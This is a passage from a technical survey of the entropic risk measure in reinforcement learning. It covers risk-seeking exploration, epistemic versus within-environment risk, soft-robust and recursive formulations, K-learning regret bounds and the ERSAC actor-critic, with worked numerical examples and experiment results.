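An agent can diversify by choosing between actions at random. Suppose two ensemble members estimate action C at 0 and 10, and action D at 10 and 0. Both members give a fair coin flip between C and D an expected value of 5, so the coin flip scores 5 at any β. At β = −0.5 either action alone scores 1.37, so the cautious agent prefers the coin flip. At β = 0.5 either action alone scores 8.63, so the optimistic agent prefers to commit to one. This preference would be worrying in a bank, but it can help an agent that has to follow one hypothesis for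 many steps to test it.

Risk-seeking measures have little place in regulation, whose purpose is to limit losses. They are more useful for exploration, if mistakes are tolerable. Applying the entropic measure to −V gives LME_θ(V), so the risk-seeking case needs no new mathematics.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) uses this reversal to help agents cooperate. Agents that learn together can settle for a mediocre joint plan because the best one looks poor whenever a partner makes a mistake. The method evaluates each agent's actions by an exponential average over what its partners might do, which gives more weight to the cases where they cooperate well. In the paper's experiments, this led to more reliable coordination than either risk-neutral learning or earlier, less principled forms of optimism. The weights apply to the partners' actions,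 not to rival value estimates, so the result supports the formula as a source of optimism but doesn't test it on an ensemble.

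## Risk within one environment and risk across possible environments

The entropic risk measure in finance does not depend on why a payoff is uncertain. The reason matters in reinforcement learning, where a policy's return R varies by chance between runs in one environment, and its expected return varies across the environments the agent considers possible. Applying the log-mean-exp to the return can rank policies in the opposite order from applying it to the expected return.

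Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar road or an unmapped one. Traffic on the familiar road is random, and the robot has learned that the return is 4 or 16, each with probability one half. The unmapped road gives the same return on every trip, either 7 or 13, and the robot assigns probability one half to each value. The expected return is 10 on each road.

| Score | β | Familiar road | Unmapped road | Ranked higher |
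|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mean-exp of the return | −0.5 | 5.38 | 8.29 | Unmapped |
| Log-mean-exp of the expected return | −0.5 | 10 | 8.29 | Familiar |
| Log-mean-exp of the return | 0.5 | 14.62 | 11.71 | Familiar |
| Log-mean-exp of the expected return | 0.5 | 10 | 11.71 | Unmapped |

Scoring the return means averaging exp(βR) over all the uncertainty, about both the traffic and the road. To score the expected return instead, we first take the plain mean within each possible environment. This averages out the traffic, so the exponential applies only to the robot's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Exploration requires scoring the expected return, as an example at β = 0.5 shows. A robot that scores returns stays on the familiar road and learns nothing, while one that scores expected returns tries the unmapped road and learns its value in one trip.

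Eriksson and Dimitrakakis define both criteria. They describe the score of the return as sensitive only to chance, but it also reflects uncertainty about the environment. For example, the unmapped road involves no chance, yet its score still drops by 1.71 at β = −0.5.

### Returns, programs and actions

Classical risk-sensitive control scores the return in a known environment, where chance is the only uncertainty. Howard and Matheson began this work, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, note that "risk-sensitive" has often served since then as a synonym for using the entropic risk measure. If the policy chooses its actions at random, that randomness also affects the return. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) applies the log-mean-exp to the action values as well, weighting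 each by its probability π(a | s) under the policy π:

V_t(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(βQ_t(s, a))

This treats the randomness in the agent's own choice of actions as a risk. At β = −0.5, a policy that chooses with equal probability between actions worth 5 and 15 scores 6.37, although its mean value is 10.

This can interfere with learning, because many algorithms explore by acting at random. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) draw the parameters of a robot's controller from a Gaussian, test them and adjust the Gaussian. Their gradient weights each trial by (1/β) exp(β(R − LME_β)). As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary policy gradient with the average return subtracted, a standard way to reduce noise. In a one-dimensional example, a risk-averse update always narrowed the Gaussian, which can end the search too early. A risk-seeking update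 could widen it, but could also point away from the best parameters when the gain from extra spread outweighed the loss in expected return.

Decugis and colleagues apply the formula to the rewards of programs sampled from a language model. Optimism makes sense here because tests can identify a working program and one success in a batch is enough. Their method, DecompRL, splits a problem into at most six functions, writes eight versions of each and tests 512 of the combinations. At the temperature of 0.03 used in one experiment, a batch of 512 programs with one success scores 0.81, and a second success adds only 0.02. The credit for one version of a function is the log-mean-exp of all the rewards minus the log-mean-exp of the rewards from programs that don't use it. When they replaced the log-mean-exp with a softmax average closer to the plain mean, the reward eventually collapsed.

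With 500,000 tokens of generated text per problem, DecompRL solved 48% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with 44% for a standard method called GRPO. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 18%, compared with 29% for GRPO. At the larger budget, the log-mean-exp without splitting solved 46% when the model trained on 16 attempts per problem, but 44% with 48 attempts and a lower temperature. A weakness of splitting is that the model learns to use fewer and fewer functions. The paper contradicts itself on how temperature affects this decline, reporting in one passage that a lower temperature speeds it up and recommending a lower temperature in another to delay it.

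In soft Q-learning, the average runs over the actions available in a state. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation by a log-sum-exp or log-mean-exp. Grau-Moya and colleagues use a version with a reference policy ρ and a parameter α > 0:

(1/α) log Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(αQ(s, a))

This resembles the formula for the random policy π, but the weights have a different role. In that formula, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent will take action a, and the exponential adjusts for the resulting risk. Here the agent starts from a habit ρ, and the softmax weights become its actual policy. By the variational formula, this policy maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the habit, which Grau-Moya and colleagues interpret as the effort of deliberation. When α = 0 the agent follows the habit, and as α grows it approaches the best action. Although the agent can make a good action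 more likely by giving it more weight, it can't do the same for a good environment.

### Planning with several candidate environments

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis proposed two early algorithms for maximising the log-mean-exp of the expected return E_μ[R] over a belief ξ about the environment μ. The first works backwards through the task and keeps a separate value function for each candidate environment:

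1. For each μ, compute Q_μ(s, a) from V_μ with the ordinary Bellman equation.
2. Score each action by its average utility Σ_μ ξ(μ) exp(βQ_μ(s, a))/β.
3. Choose the action with the highest score in each state.
4. Set V_μ(s) to Q_μ for the chosen action, in every candidate, and repeat until the values settle.

The exponential affects only the choice in steps 2 and 3. Each V_μ is still the ordinary value of the shared policy in environment μ, so it includes no risk premium.

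The algorithm is approximate and can miss the best policy, as the two roads show. Suppose that on the way to the fork the robot earns 6 if the unmapped road is the bad one and nothing otherwise, and that it learns the amount only after the delivery. Over the whole journey, the unmapped road has an expected return of 13 in both environments. The familiar road has an expected return of 16 or 10, which scores 11.29 at β = −0.5, so the unmapped road scores higher under the objective. But at the fork the algorithm compares only the returns still to come, which score 10 for the familiar road and 8.29 for the unmapped one, so it takes the familiar road. The early reward affects the ranking because it differs between environments, whereas adding the same constant to every value would not.

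Their second algorithm avoids this problem by improving the whole policy at once. The gradient of the objective is

Σ_μ w_μ ∇E_μ[R], with w_μ proportional to ξ(μ) exp(βE_μ[R])

These are the softmax weights again, so a cautious agent learns mostly from the environments where its policy does badly. The agent has to estimate each E_μ[R] by simulation, so randomness within an environment still affects the score. If it averages M runs, the noise adds roughly (β/2) × Var(R)/M to the score. For the familiar road at β = −0.5, the noise from averaging ten runs would lower the score by about 0.9. Sampling many environments also takes a lot of computation, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis name as an obstacle to larger problems.

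They tested the first algorithm on a small grid in which stepping into water carries a penalty of 10, every other move carries a penalty of 0.1, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent wasn't told which of two nearly identical grids it was in. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best risk-neutral policy, and averaged it over about 100 runs. Regret increased as the agent became more risk-seeking, which they attribute to too much exploration. Risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing slightly in how often they fell into the water. Optimism about unknown environments therefore didn't help in a task where mistakes are heavily penalised and there is little to discover.

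The second algorithm was tested on an investor's problem. At each step the agent can take an option's current payoff or pay 0.1 to wait, for at most 20 steps. Before discounting, the payoff doubles or halves between steps, and the probability of doubling is 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. The agent was overly cautious at β = −0.001, but at β = −0.01 and −0.1 it behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral learner. The setting closest to zero should have had the least effect. The paper doesn't explain the result. Noise in training is a plausible cause, and the experiment is weak evidence that β controls caution in practice.

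### One parameter for actions and one for environments

Grau-Moya and colleagues combine the average over actions with an average over environments in a single recursion. Written from the inside out, with ξ for the agent's belief, it has three layers:

q_μ(s, a) = E_μ[r + γF(s′)]

U(s, a) = (1/β) log E_ξ[exp(βq_μ(s, a))]

F(s) = (1/α) log Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(αU(s, a))

The first layer takes the plain mean over random next states, so the agent is neutral to the risk within an environment. In the second layer, β sets the agent's attitude to uncertainty about which environment it is in, and can be positive or negative. In the third, α sets how far the agent departs from its habit. In the two-road example with β = −0.5, the second layer gives a value of 10 for the familiar road and 8.29 for the other. With α = 1 and no initial preference, the robot takes the familiar road 85% of the time, and F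 is 9.47.

As α → ∞, the agent always takes the action with the highest U. In this limit, it becomes a Bayesian planner as β → 0 and a robust planner as β → −∞. If its belief also converges to the true environment, β has no effect and the recursion is standard value iteration.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the recursion has exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it. If the updates start from F = 0, the error after i updates is at most γ^i η/(1 − γ), where η is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, 66 updates bring the error below 0.01, whatever α and β are.

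The grid world has a goal worth 1, holes worth −1 and "chance tiles" that push the agent in directions it doesn't know in advance. With β = 400 the agent planned its route across the chance tiles, and with β = −400 it avoided them. At α = 3 the agent often made random moves and kept to wide corridors away from the holes, while at α = 11 it moved precisely enough to use the narrow, shorter ones.

In a second experiment, the agent updated its belief during 300 steps. Both a low α and a high β led to more visits to the chance tiles. After the agent had learned, a low α kept it making random mistakes, while the effect of β faded as the agent's uncertainty decreased. However, a high β could make the agent persist with a bad policy, and early in learning the agent with β = 0.2 did better than those with β = 5 or 20.

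### Soft-robust optimisation

Robust planning guards against the worst environment, which can be far too cautious if that environment is very unlikely. Soft-robust methods weigh the environments by a belief instead. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, keep the average expected return as the objective and use the log-mean-exp as a constraint:

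maximise E_ξ[E_μ[R]] subject to LME_β(E_μ[R]) ≥ b

Here β is negative, and the designer chooses the floor b. This separates the goal from the safety requirement. If the policy with the best average already meets the floor, β has no effect.

They enforce the constraint with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which should rise while the policy violates the constraint. Working out the signs gives the gradient from environment μ a weight proportional to 1 + λ|β| exp(βE_μ[R]), so environments with low expected return count for more. The published formula has a minus sign instead of the plus, which would make them count for less. The paper doesn't make clear whether the experiments used that formula.

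The results match the intended objective. The agent chose among three assets, with β = −0.9 and a floor of 1. By the Gaussian formula, the first asset (mean 0, standard deviation 1) scores −0.45 and the second (mean 4, standard deviation 6) scores −12.2. The third has a heavy upper tail but never pays less than 1, so it is the only one that meets the floor. A risk-neutral learner chose the second asset, and the soft-robust learner chose the third. However, the spread in these payoffs comes mostly from chance.

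A test on balancing a pole on a moving cart is more relevant here because the cart's motion is deterministic, so all the uncertainty is about the model. A method averse only to the risk from randomness within an environment had the same high variance of returns as the risk-neutral method. The soft-robust method cut that variance by more than half, with nearly the same mean return.

### Applying the rule once or at every step

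A designer can score a whole policy in each candidate environment and combine the scores once, as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do, or combine values across the candidates inside every Bellman update, as Grau-Moya and colleagues do. The second approach treats the environment as if it were redrawn from the belief at each step.

If we divide the unmapped road into ten segments, each pays 0.7 when the road is bad and 1.3 when it is good. If the road stays the same throughout, the total is 7 or 13 and scores 8.29 at β = −0.5. If the road's condition is instead redrawn independently for each segment, good and bad segments largely cancel out. The log-mean-exp is additive over independent segments, so the score rises to 9.78 and the risk premium shrinks from −1.71 to −0.22. To restore the original premium, the designer would need β = −5, because the sum of ten independent segment scores at β equals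 the score of the whole unchanging road at β/10.

Redrawing the environment at each step can change even the plain average. In the example from Benyamine and colleagues of a process with an unknown probability of continuing, the average value is 2.56 only if that probability stays fixed, because the process then lasts a long time in the cases where it is likely to continue. If the probability is redrawn at each step, the value solves V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, which gives 1.82.

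Redrawing makes planning easier. Benyamine and colleagues ask which risk measures, applied to the expected return across environments, satisfy a Bellman equation that uses the same measure at every step. They consider discounted processes in which the uncertainties about different states are independent, and assume that the measure depends only on the distribution of values and never falls when every value rises. Only the worst case and the best case qualify when the environment is fixed. With redrawing, the only other measure that qualifies is the mean. Any measure that qualifies must be positively homogeneous, which rules out the log-mean-exp at every finite, nonzero β.

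This may seem to conflict with the log-mean-exp's reputation for time consistency, which means that a plan that is best now remains best when the agent reaches its later steps. Marthe and colleagues point out that in a known environment the entropic measure has a policy that is optimal for every later subproblem, which isn't true of risk measures in general. The reason is the tower property:

LME_β(X) = LME_β(LME_β(X | Y))

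An agent can score X for each possible value of Y, then score those results, and get the same answer as scoring X directly, provided both steps use the same exponential. The epistemic objective takes a plain mean over chance within each environment and then applies an exponential across environments, so a planner can't break it into steps this way.

Russel and colleagues cite time consistency as the reason their policy needn't depend on history. The later theorem undermines that argument. Even a risk-neutral agent in a fixed, unknown environment can need a policy that depends on history, because past observations are evidence about which environment it is in. The theorem does not rule out gradient methods, which optimise the whole-policy objective directly, or planners that add information to the state.

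### Discounting and the recursive alternative

Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, apply the log-mean-exp to the total discounted return, with the same β for chance and for the unknown environment. Their exact Bellman equation uses βγᵗ, the parameter that discounting requires at step t:

v_t(s) = max over a of LME_{βγᵗ}[r(s, a) + γv_{t+1}(s′)]

A policy that changes with time is awkward to compute if the task never ends. But the agent becomes nearly risk-neutral as βγᵗ shrinks towards zero, so Hau and colleagues compute the cautious policy for the first T steps and use the risk-neutral one afterwards. For β < 0, the loss from this approximation is at most |β|(Δr)²γ^(2T)/(8(1 − γ)²), where Δr is the range of the rewards. With β = −0.5, γ = 0.9 and Δr = 1, this bound is below 0.01 once T reaches 31.

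Hau and colleagues assume that the environment is redrawn at every step, which makes the tower property apply. They prove that the agent's uncertainty about the environment then affects its plan only through the average transition probabilities. A robot that knows a coin is fair makes the same plan as one that doesn't know the coin's bias but expects 50% heads on average. The method is therefore averse to the combined randomness, with no separate aversion to uncertainty about the environment.

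Their experiments measured the effect of the changing parameter by scoring each method on the entropic value at risk of its return at the 1% level, where higher is better.

| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| β shrinking as βγᵗ | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Constant β | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| Risk-neutral | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

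In river-swim, a small uncertainty about the model has a large effect on the return, and caution helps. In the population task, the uncertainty is large but has little effect on the return, and the overly cautious methods did worse than the risk-neutral one. The comparison favours the method of Hau and colleagues because it maximises the same score that the comparison uses and builds in the redrawing used in the tests.

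A constant β is a mistake only if the goal is to score the total discounted return. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, make it the definition of the goal instead:

V(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + γ LME_β[V(s′)]}

Each update shrinks differences between value functions by the factor γ, so the solution is unique, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The drawback is that V(s) is no longer the certainty equivalent of the total reward. The agent also stays as sensitive to distant risks as to near ones. With β = 0.5, a recursive agent prefers lottery B to lottery A at every step, without the switch at step 12 that discounting caused.

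Mortensen and Talebi treat the two goals as different modelling choices. Scoring the total return is easier to interpret, but it may let a policy pass through dangerous states as long as the overall risk stays acceptable. With a negative β, the recursive version discourages entering such states at every step, which can be prudent or excessive.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to learn a recursive policy from data grows exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ) in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the upper bound on this number to the same exponential rate as the lower bound.

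In these recursive methods, β applies to the randomness of the next state, not to the agent's uncertainty about the transition probabilities. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) handles that uncertainty separately for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. The method estimates the transition probabilities from the data and subtracts a penalty from the rewards to allow for poor coverage. The agent can therefore seek risk in the random outcomes it has data about and remain pessimistic about actions that the data barely cover.

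## K-learning: exploration by exponential utility with a regret guarantee

When an agent is in a fixed but unknown environment, applying the log-mean-exp to its uncertainty one step at a time gives an upper bound on the exact answer, though generally not the exact answer itself. An upper bound is enough for exploration. K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, uses this to give every action an optimistic value that reflects the agent's uncertainty, with a proven limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning.

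### Regret and Bayesian regret

Regret is the reward that an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. Over N episodes of L steps each, or T = NL steps in all, it is

Regret = Σ_t [V\*(s₁) − V^{π_t}(s₁)]

where π_t is the policy in episode t and s₁ the starting state. An agent that forever chooses at random between two actions worth 10 and 9 loses 0.5 per step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows only like √T, the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

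Bayesian regret is the average of this quantity over environments drawn from the agent's prior. A bound on this average allows poor results in environments that are unlikely under the prior. Frequentist bounds hold for each environment separately, so researchers generally regard them as stronger.

### From certainty equivalents to K-values

K-learning starts from the agent's posterior over the optimal action values Q\*. The certainty equivalent of an action is

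C(s, a) = τ log E[exp(Q\*(s, a)/τ)]

which is the log-mean-exp with β = 1/τ, so the agent becomes risk-neutral as τ → ∞.

The agent also needs to know how good the best action is likely to be. Two inequalities give a bound:

E[max over a of Q\*(s, a)] ≤ τ log E[max over a of exp(Q\*(s, a)/τ)]

≤ τ log Σ_a E[exp(Q\*(s, a)/τ)] = τ log Σ_a exp(C(s, a)/τ)

The first is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. The formula averages over the belief but sums over the actions. Summing can raise the result by as much as τ log A, where A is the number of actions. The proof needs this margin because any action might turn out to be the best.

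We can treat A and B from the running example as the arms of a bandit, a problem with only one state and one step per episode. At τ = 2 their certainty equivalents are 10.10 and 12.07, and the upper bound on the expected value of the better arm is 12.70. If the estimates for the two arms are independent, that expected value is 11.04.

In a problem with several steps, an agent must carry uncertainty about later rewards back to earlier states. The optimal value of an action at step h is its mean reward plus the average optimal value of the next state. Only exponential utility allows these two terms to be treated separately. K-learning does this and bounds each term under certain assumptions.

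The belief about each mean reward must be sub-Gaussian and must narrow with data at least as fast as a Gaussian belief would. After n visits, the remaining uncertainty about the mean reward then adds at most σ²/(2τ(n + 1)) to the certainty equivalent, for some constant σ.

The transition probabilities are harder, because they multiply the unknown values of the next states. O'Donoghue assumes a Dirichlet prior, a standard belief about probabilities that the agent updates by counting outcomes. He also assumes that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the values of the possible next states differ by at most L − h. For fixed next-state values, a Gaussian with variance (L − h)²/(n + 1) and the same mean as the true belief has at least as high an expected exponential as that belief. Using this Gaussian adds a second bonus of (L − h)²/(2τ(n + 1)).

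What remains is an average over next states inside the exponential. Jensen's inequality lets the agent take the plain average outside instead, without losing the upper bound. The result is a Bellman inequality for C. The K-values are the numbers that satisfy it with equality (the letter has nothing to do with the number of ensemble members):

K_h(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + [σ² + (L − h)²]/[2τ(n + 1)] + Σ_s′ P̄(s′ | s, a) τ log Σ_a′ exp(K_{h+1}(s′, a′)/τ)

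Here r̄ and P̄ are the posterior means of the rewards and transition probabilities, and the K-values after the last step are zero. The agent computes the K-values backwards from the end of the episode. Raising a later value never lowers an earlier one, so K_h(s, a) ≥ C_h(s, a) ≥ E[Q\*_h(s, a)] for every step, state and action. The agent adds a bonus to each estimated reward, then solves a Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. The bonus accounts for uncertainty about the transition probabilities, but not for the randomness of the next state when those probabilities are known.

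### The policy and the regret bound

The policy follows from another way to write the log-sum-exp:

τ log Σ_a exp(K(s, a)/τ) = max over π of {Σ_a π(a | s) K(s, a) + τH(π)}

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice. The policy that attains the maximum chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(K(s, a)/τ). In the bandit example, B's probability is

exp(12.07/2)/[exp(10.10/2) + exp(12.07/2)] = 0.73

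The same τ therefore controls how much the agent values uncertainty and how randomly it acts.

The left-hand side of this equation is at least the expected optimal value. Subtracting the value that the policy itself expects to earn gives a bound on the regret. The estimated rewards cancel at every step, leaving only the entropy terms and the bonuses:

regret in one episode ≤ Σ_h E[τH(π) + (σ² + L²)/(2τ(n + 1))]

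The entropy is at most log A. The bonuses for one state and action add up slowly, because successive visits contribute in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and this sum grows only logarithmically. With X states and a constant τ, the total regret is at most

τT log A + (σ² + L²)XA(1 + log N)/(2τ)

A large τ makes the first term large, since the agent acts too randomly. A small τ makes the second term large, since the agent is too optimistic. The best compromise makes τ proportional to 1/√T, apart from logarithms. An agent that doesn't know T in advance can use the schedule

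τ_t = √[(σ² + L²)XA(1 + log t)/(4tL log A)]

in episode t, and the Bayesian regret is then at most

2√[(σ² + L²)XAT log A (1 + log(T/L))]

The proof requires that no state recurs within an episode. If some states do, the designer can include the step number in the state, which multiplies the number of states by L. With S original states, the regret bound is Õ(L√(SAT)) if no state recurs and Õ(L^{3/2}√(SAT)) if the step number has to be added, where Õ omits logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee better than Ω(√(LSAT)) on every problem, so the second bound is a factor of L above this lower bound. The comparison is rough, because the lower bound doesn't rest on K-learning's assumptions about the prior.

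For bandits, the assumptions on transitions are unnecessary and the bound becomes 2σ√[TA log A (1 + log T)]. With ten arms, σ = 1 and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 10,700, or 0.11 per round. If the arms' mean rewards come from a standard normal distribution, an agent that chooses at random loses 1.54 per round.

Under the bandit version of the schedule with these ten arms, τ falls from 1.04 in the first round to 0.25 in the 100th and 0.03 in the 10,000th. Measured by β, the agent becomes about thirty times more risk-seeking as it learns, but its uncertainty shrinks at the same time. The bonus is of order √t/n, so it fades for arms the agent pulls often and grows for those it neglects. An arm with ten pulls has a bonus of 0.18 in round 100, which rises to 1.4 by round 10,000 if the agent has not pulled it again.

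Since n cannot exceed t, the bonus is at least of order 1/√n, like a standard-deviation bonus. The rising β therefore keeps the variance bonus from shrinking too fast, which O'Donoghue notes is necessary for regret of order √T.

### Choosing τ by convex optimisation

The schedule depends only on the episode number and the size of the problem. A better choice would also reflect what the agent has learned. Every τ gives a valid upper bound on the expected optimal value, so the agent can look for the τ that gives the lowest:

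minimise E[τ log Σ_a exp(K₁(s₁, a)/τ)]

over τ and all the K-values together, with each K-value at least as large as the right-hand side of its Bellman equation. The problem is convex because the log-sum-exp is convex and remains so when τ varies in this way, so it has no false local minima. Standard solvers can handle it, although the agent has to solve it again in every episode.

For A and B, the bound is 16.78 at τ = 10, where most of the excess comes from the margin for random choice. At τ = 0.2 it is 14.68, and most of the excess comes from valuing B at close to its highest estimate. The minimum is 12.67 at about τ = 2.3, where the agent chooses B 67% of the time.

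O'Donoghue proves that this also minimises an upper bound on the regret of the episode, so the regret guarantee for the schedule also applies here. The proof covers only this objective, so it doesn't justify adjusting β by minimising some other function of the estimates.

### Comparison with soft Q-learning and Thompson sampling

Soft Q-learning with a fixed temperature works in the same way, but uses the mean estimates without a bonus. At τ = 2 it chooses B 38% of the time, and would still do so if all five estimates for B were 9, whereas K-learning's probability of choosing B would fall from 73% to 37%.

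Thompson sampling draws one environment from the posterior at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for it. Bootstrapped deep Q-learning approximates this by following a random ensemble member for a whole episode. With arms A and B, Thompson sampling draws one estimate for each and chooses the higher. If ties are split evenly, it selects B 32% of the time, which is the probability that B is the better arm under the agent's belief.

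*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) compares the three methods on a bandit with N actions. One action gives a reward of 1, another gives 2 or −2 with equal prior probability, and the rest give 0.999. The rewards have no noise, so trying the uncertain action once is enough to identify the best action.

Trying the uncertain action immediately is best and has a Bayesian regret of 1.5, because the agent loses 3 if the action is bad and nothing if it is good. Thompson sampling has a regret of 2, because it sometimes delays trying the action when it is good. K-learning has a regret of at most 2.2. The regret of soft Q-learning grows at least in proportion to N.

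With 100 actions and β = 6, exponential utility gives the uncertain action a certainty equivalent of 1.88, although its mean is 0. K-learning so has about a 67% chance of trying it in the first round, while soft Q-learning, which uses the mean, tries it about once in 40,000 rounds. A lower β makes soft Q-learning more random, but even choosing uniformly takes 100 rounds on average to find the action.

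O'Donoghue and colleagues also prove that K-learning can't stray too far from the probabilities that Thompson sampling uses. If p(a) is the posterior probability that action a is best, then

τ log Σ_a exp(K(s, a)/τ) ≥ E[V\*(s)] + τ KL(p‖π)

For A and B at τ = 2, the left-hand side exceeds the expected optimal value by 1.66, so the relative entropy can be at most 0.83, and it is actually 0.36. Because p is the first argument, KL(p‖π) would be infinite if π gave no probability to an action that might be best, so K-learning can never rule such an action out.

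In O'Donoghue's experiments with ten-armed bandits over 100,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret when the agent's assumptions were correct. K-learning with the optimised τ came next, then K-learning with the schedule, and UCB, a standard confidence-bound method, came last. The order changed when the assumptions were wrong. In one test, half the arms had mean rewards centred on 0 and half on 3, but the agents' priors had the two groups swapped. Thompson sampling didn't recover within the experiment, while K-learning did about as well as UCB, which uses no prior. When the rewards were noisier than the agents assumed, Thompson sampling's regret again seemed to grow linearly, and K-learning was affected much less. K-learning's extra optimism gives some protection against a belief that is wrong or too confident, a common problem with ensembles.

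DeepSea tests exploration over many steps. The agent starts at the top left of an L × L grid and moves down one row at each step, choosing left or right. Moving right gives a small negative reward, and the only large reward is at the bottom right. At L = 30, an agent that moves at random has about one chance in a billion of getting there. O'Donoghue's version adds noise to the rewards and sometimes moves the agent left when it chooses right. The table gives regret as a multiple of the lowest in each column, averaged over five runs.

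| Method | L = 10 | L = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| K-learning, optimised τ | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| K-learning, scheduled τ | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| RLSVI (approximate Thompson sampling) | 6.18 | 7.05 |
| UCBVI (confidence bounds) | 37.01 | 7.08 |
| UCRL2 (confidence bounds) | 40.86 | 6.70 |
| Mostly greedy, 5% random actions | 31.82 | 6.12 |

K-learning performed best on the larger grid and Thompson sampling on the smaller one. O'Donoghue doesn't claim that either is better in general, given the five runs and the similar guarantees. The four worst methods have similar regret at L = 30, probably because none of them had learned the route by the end.

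These experiments use exact Bayesian updates, which are impossible for large neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore approximated the posterior over Q-values with an ensemble of 20 small networks with prior functions. K-learning and Thompson sampling handled large DeepSea grids, but soft Q-learning did not.

O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, point out other limitations of Thompson sampling. Even small errors in its posterior samples can cause linear regret, and the same can happen with correct samples if the agent faces an opponent or has to respect constraints. They instead optimise the policy directly against an upper bound like K-learning's, and a designer can add constraints to this optimisation.

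### The epistemic-risk-seeking actor-critic

K-learning needs a model of the environment and a separate calculation for every state. In 2023, O'Donoghue adapted it to neural networks as the epistemic-risk-seeking actor-critic, or ERSAC. An actor-critic trains a policy, the actor, alongside a value estimate, the critic, which tells it which actions to make more likely. ERSAC also learns τ. (Chenreddy and Delage use the same acronym for an offline method that does the opposite, training on the worst-case value over a set of plausible ones.)

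The objective is the expected total, over an episode, of estimated rewards, uncertainty bonuses and entropy:

J(π, τ) = E_π Σ_h [r̄ + σ²/(2τ) + τH(π)]

where σ² now varies with the state and action. The policy is trained to maximise J, and τ is adjusted to minimise it. In game theory, this is a zero-sum game between two players. Its solution is the K-learning policy with the optimised τ, provided that the policy can take any form.

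The regret in an episode is at most τ times the relative entropy from the current policy to the best optimistic policy, plus the optimism, which is the amount by which J exceeds the policy's ordinary expected value. Training the policy reduces the first term and adjusting τ reduces the second, so the opposing players jointly lower the bound on regret.

For a fixed policy, setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives

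τ = √[E Σ_h σ²/(2 E Σ_h H(π))]

If the standard deviations all fall to a tenth, so does τ. The bonus σ²/(2τ) then also falls to a tenth, whereas with a fixed τ it would fall to a hundredth, so it scales like a standard deviation. The entropy term shrinks at the same rate. Ordinary actor-critic methods often add a fixed entropy term, which makes actions more random without directing them towards what the agent doesn't know.

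If the agent solves the game exactly in every episode, its Bayesian regret is at most Õ(σ√(SAT)), where σ is a constant that sets the scale of the uncertainty. With σ of order L, this matches the earlier bound. If the policy network can't represent the best optimistic policy exactly, the bound gains a linear term, εT. In practice, ERSAC takes small gradient steps instead of solving the game, and O'Donoghue has no regret guarantee for that version.

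ERSAC estimates its uncertainty, σ², as the variance of the predictions from an ensemble of ten reward predictors with prior functions. So the ensemble members estimate immediate rewards rather than long-term values, and the Gaussian formula replaces the log-mean-exp. The experiments are good evidence for epistemic risk-seeking, but they don't show whether the exact formula does better than a variance bonus.

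On DeepSea, O'Donoghue compared four methods that used neural networks, with a limit of 100,000 episodes.

| Method | Largest depth solved, approximately |
|---|---|
| Actor-critic without exploration bonus | 14 |
| Actor-critic with a tuned standard-deviation bonus | 50 |
| Bootstrapped deep Q-learning, ten members | 50 |
| ERSAC | 100, the largest in the comparison |

The ordinary actor-critic also had to learn to predict rewards, so any benefit this extra task brought to the network wasn't unique to ERSAC. The standard-deviation bonus used the same ensemble as ERSAC, so ERSAC's advantage came from how the agent used its uncertainty. The number of episodes ERSAC needed grew roughly with the square of the depth, while K-learning's worst-case bound suggests growth with the cube. In a separate test at depth 250, with some settings changed to suit longer episodes, 99 of 100 runs reached the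 goal within a million episodes.

O'Donoghue also tested ERSAC with fixed values of τ. The best fixed value did as well as learning τ, but small departures from it made the agent much less reliable. When ERSAC learned τ, it solved almost all the grids from a wide range of starting values. This robustness is the strongest practical argument for learning τ, since a designer seldom knows the best value in advance.

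Reusing old experience made ERSAC about four times as data-efficient on DeepSea, but only after O'Donoghue added fixed random noise to the stored rewards. Without the noise, repeated training on the same data made the reward predictors agree too soon, and the agent did worse than with no reuse. Even with the noise, reuse made the agent somewhat less reliable. At depth 100, 93 of 100 runs reached the goal, compared with 99 without reuse.

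The gains on Atari were more modest. Over 57 games and five runs, ERSAC with reuse reached the best median score of a comparable actor-critic in about 1.8 times fewer frames. Their shared settings had been tuned for the actor-critic. Of seven games known for difficult exploration, ERSAC did better than the actor-critic on four, including Montezuma's Revenge.

### A temperature for each state and action

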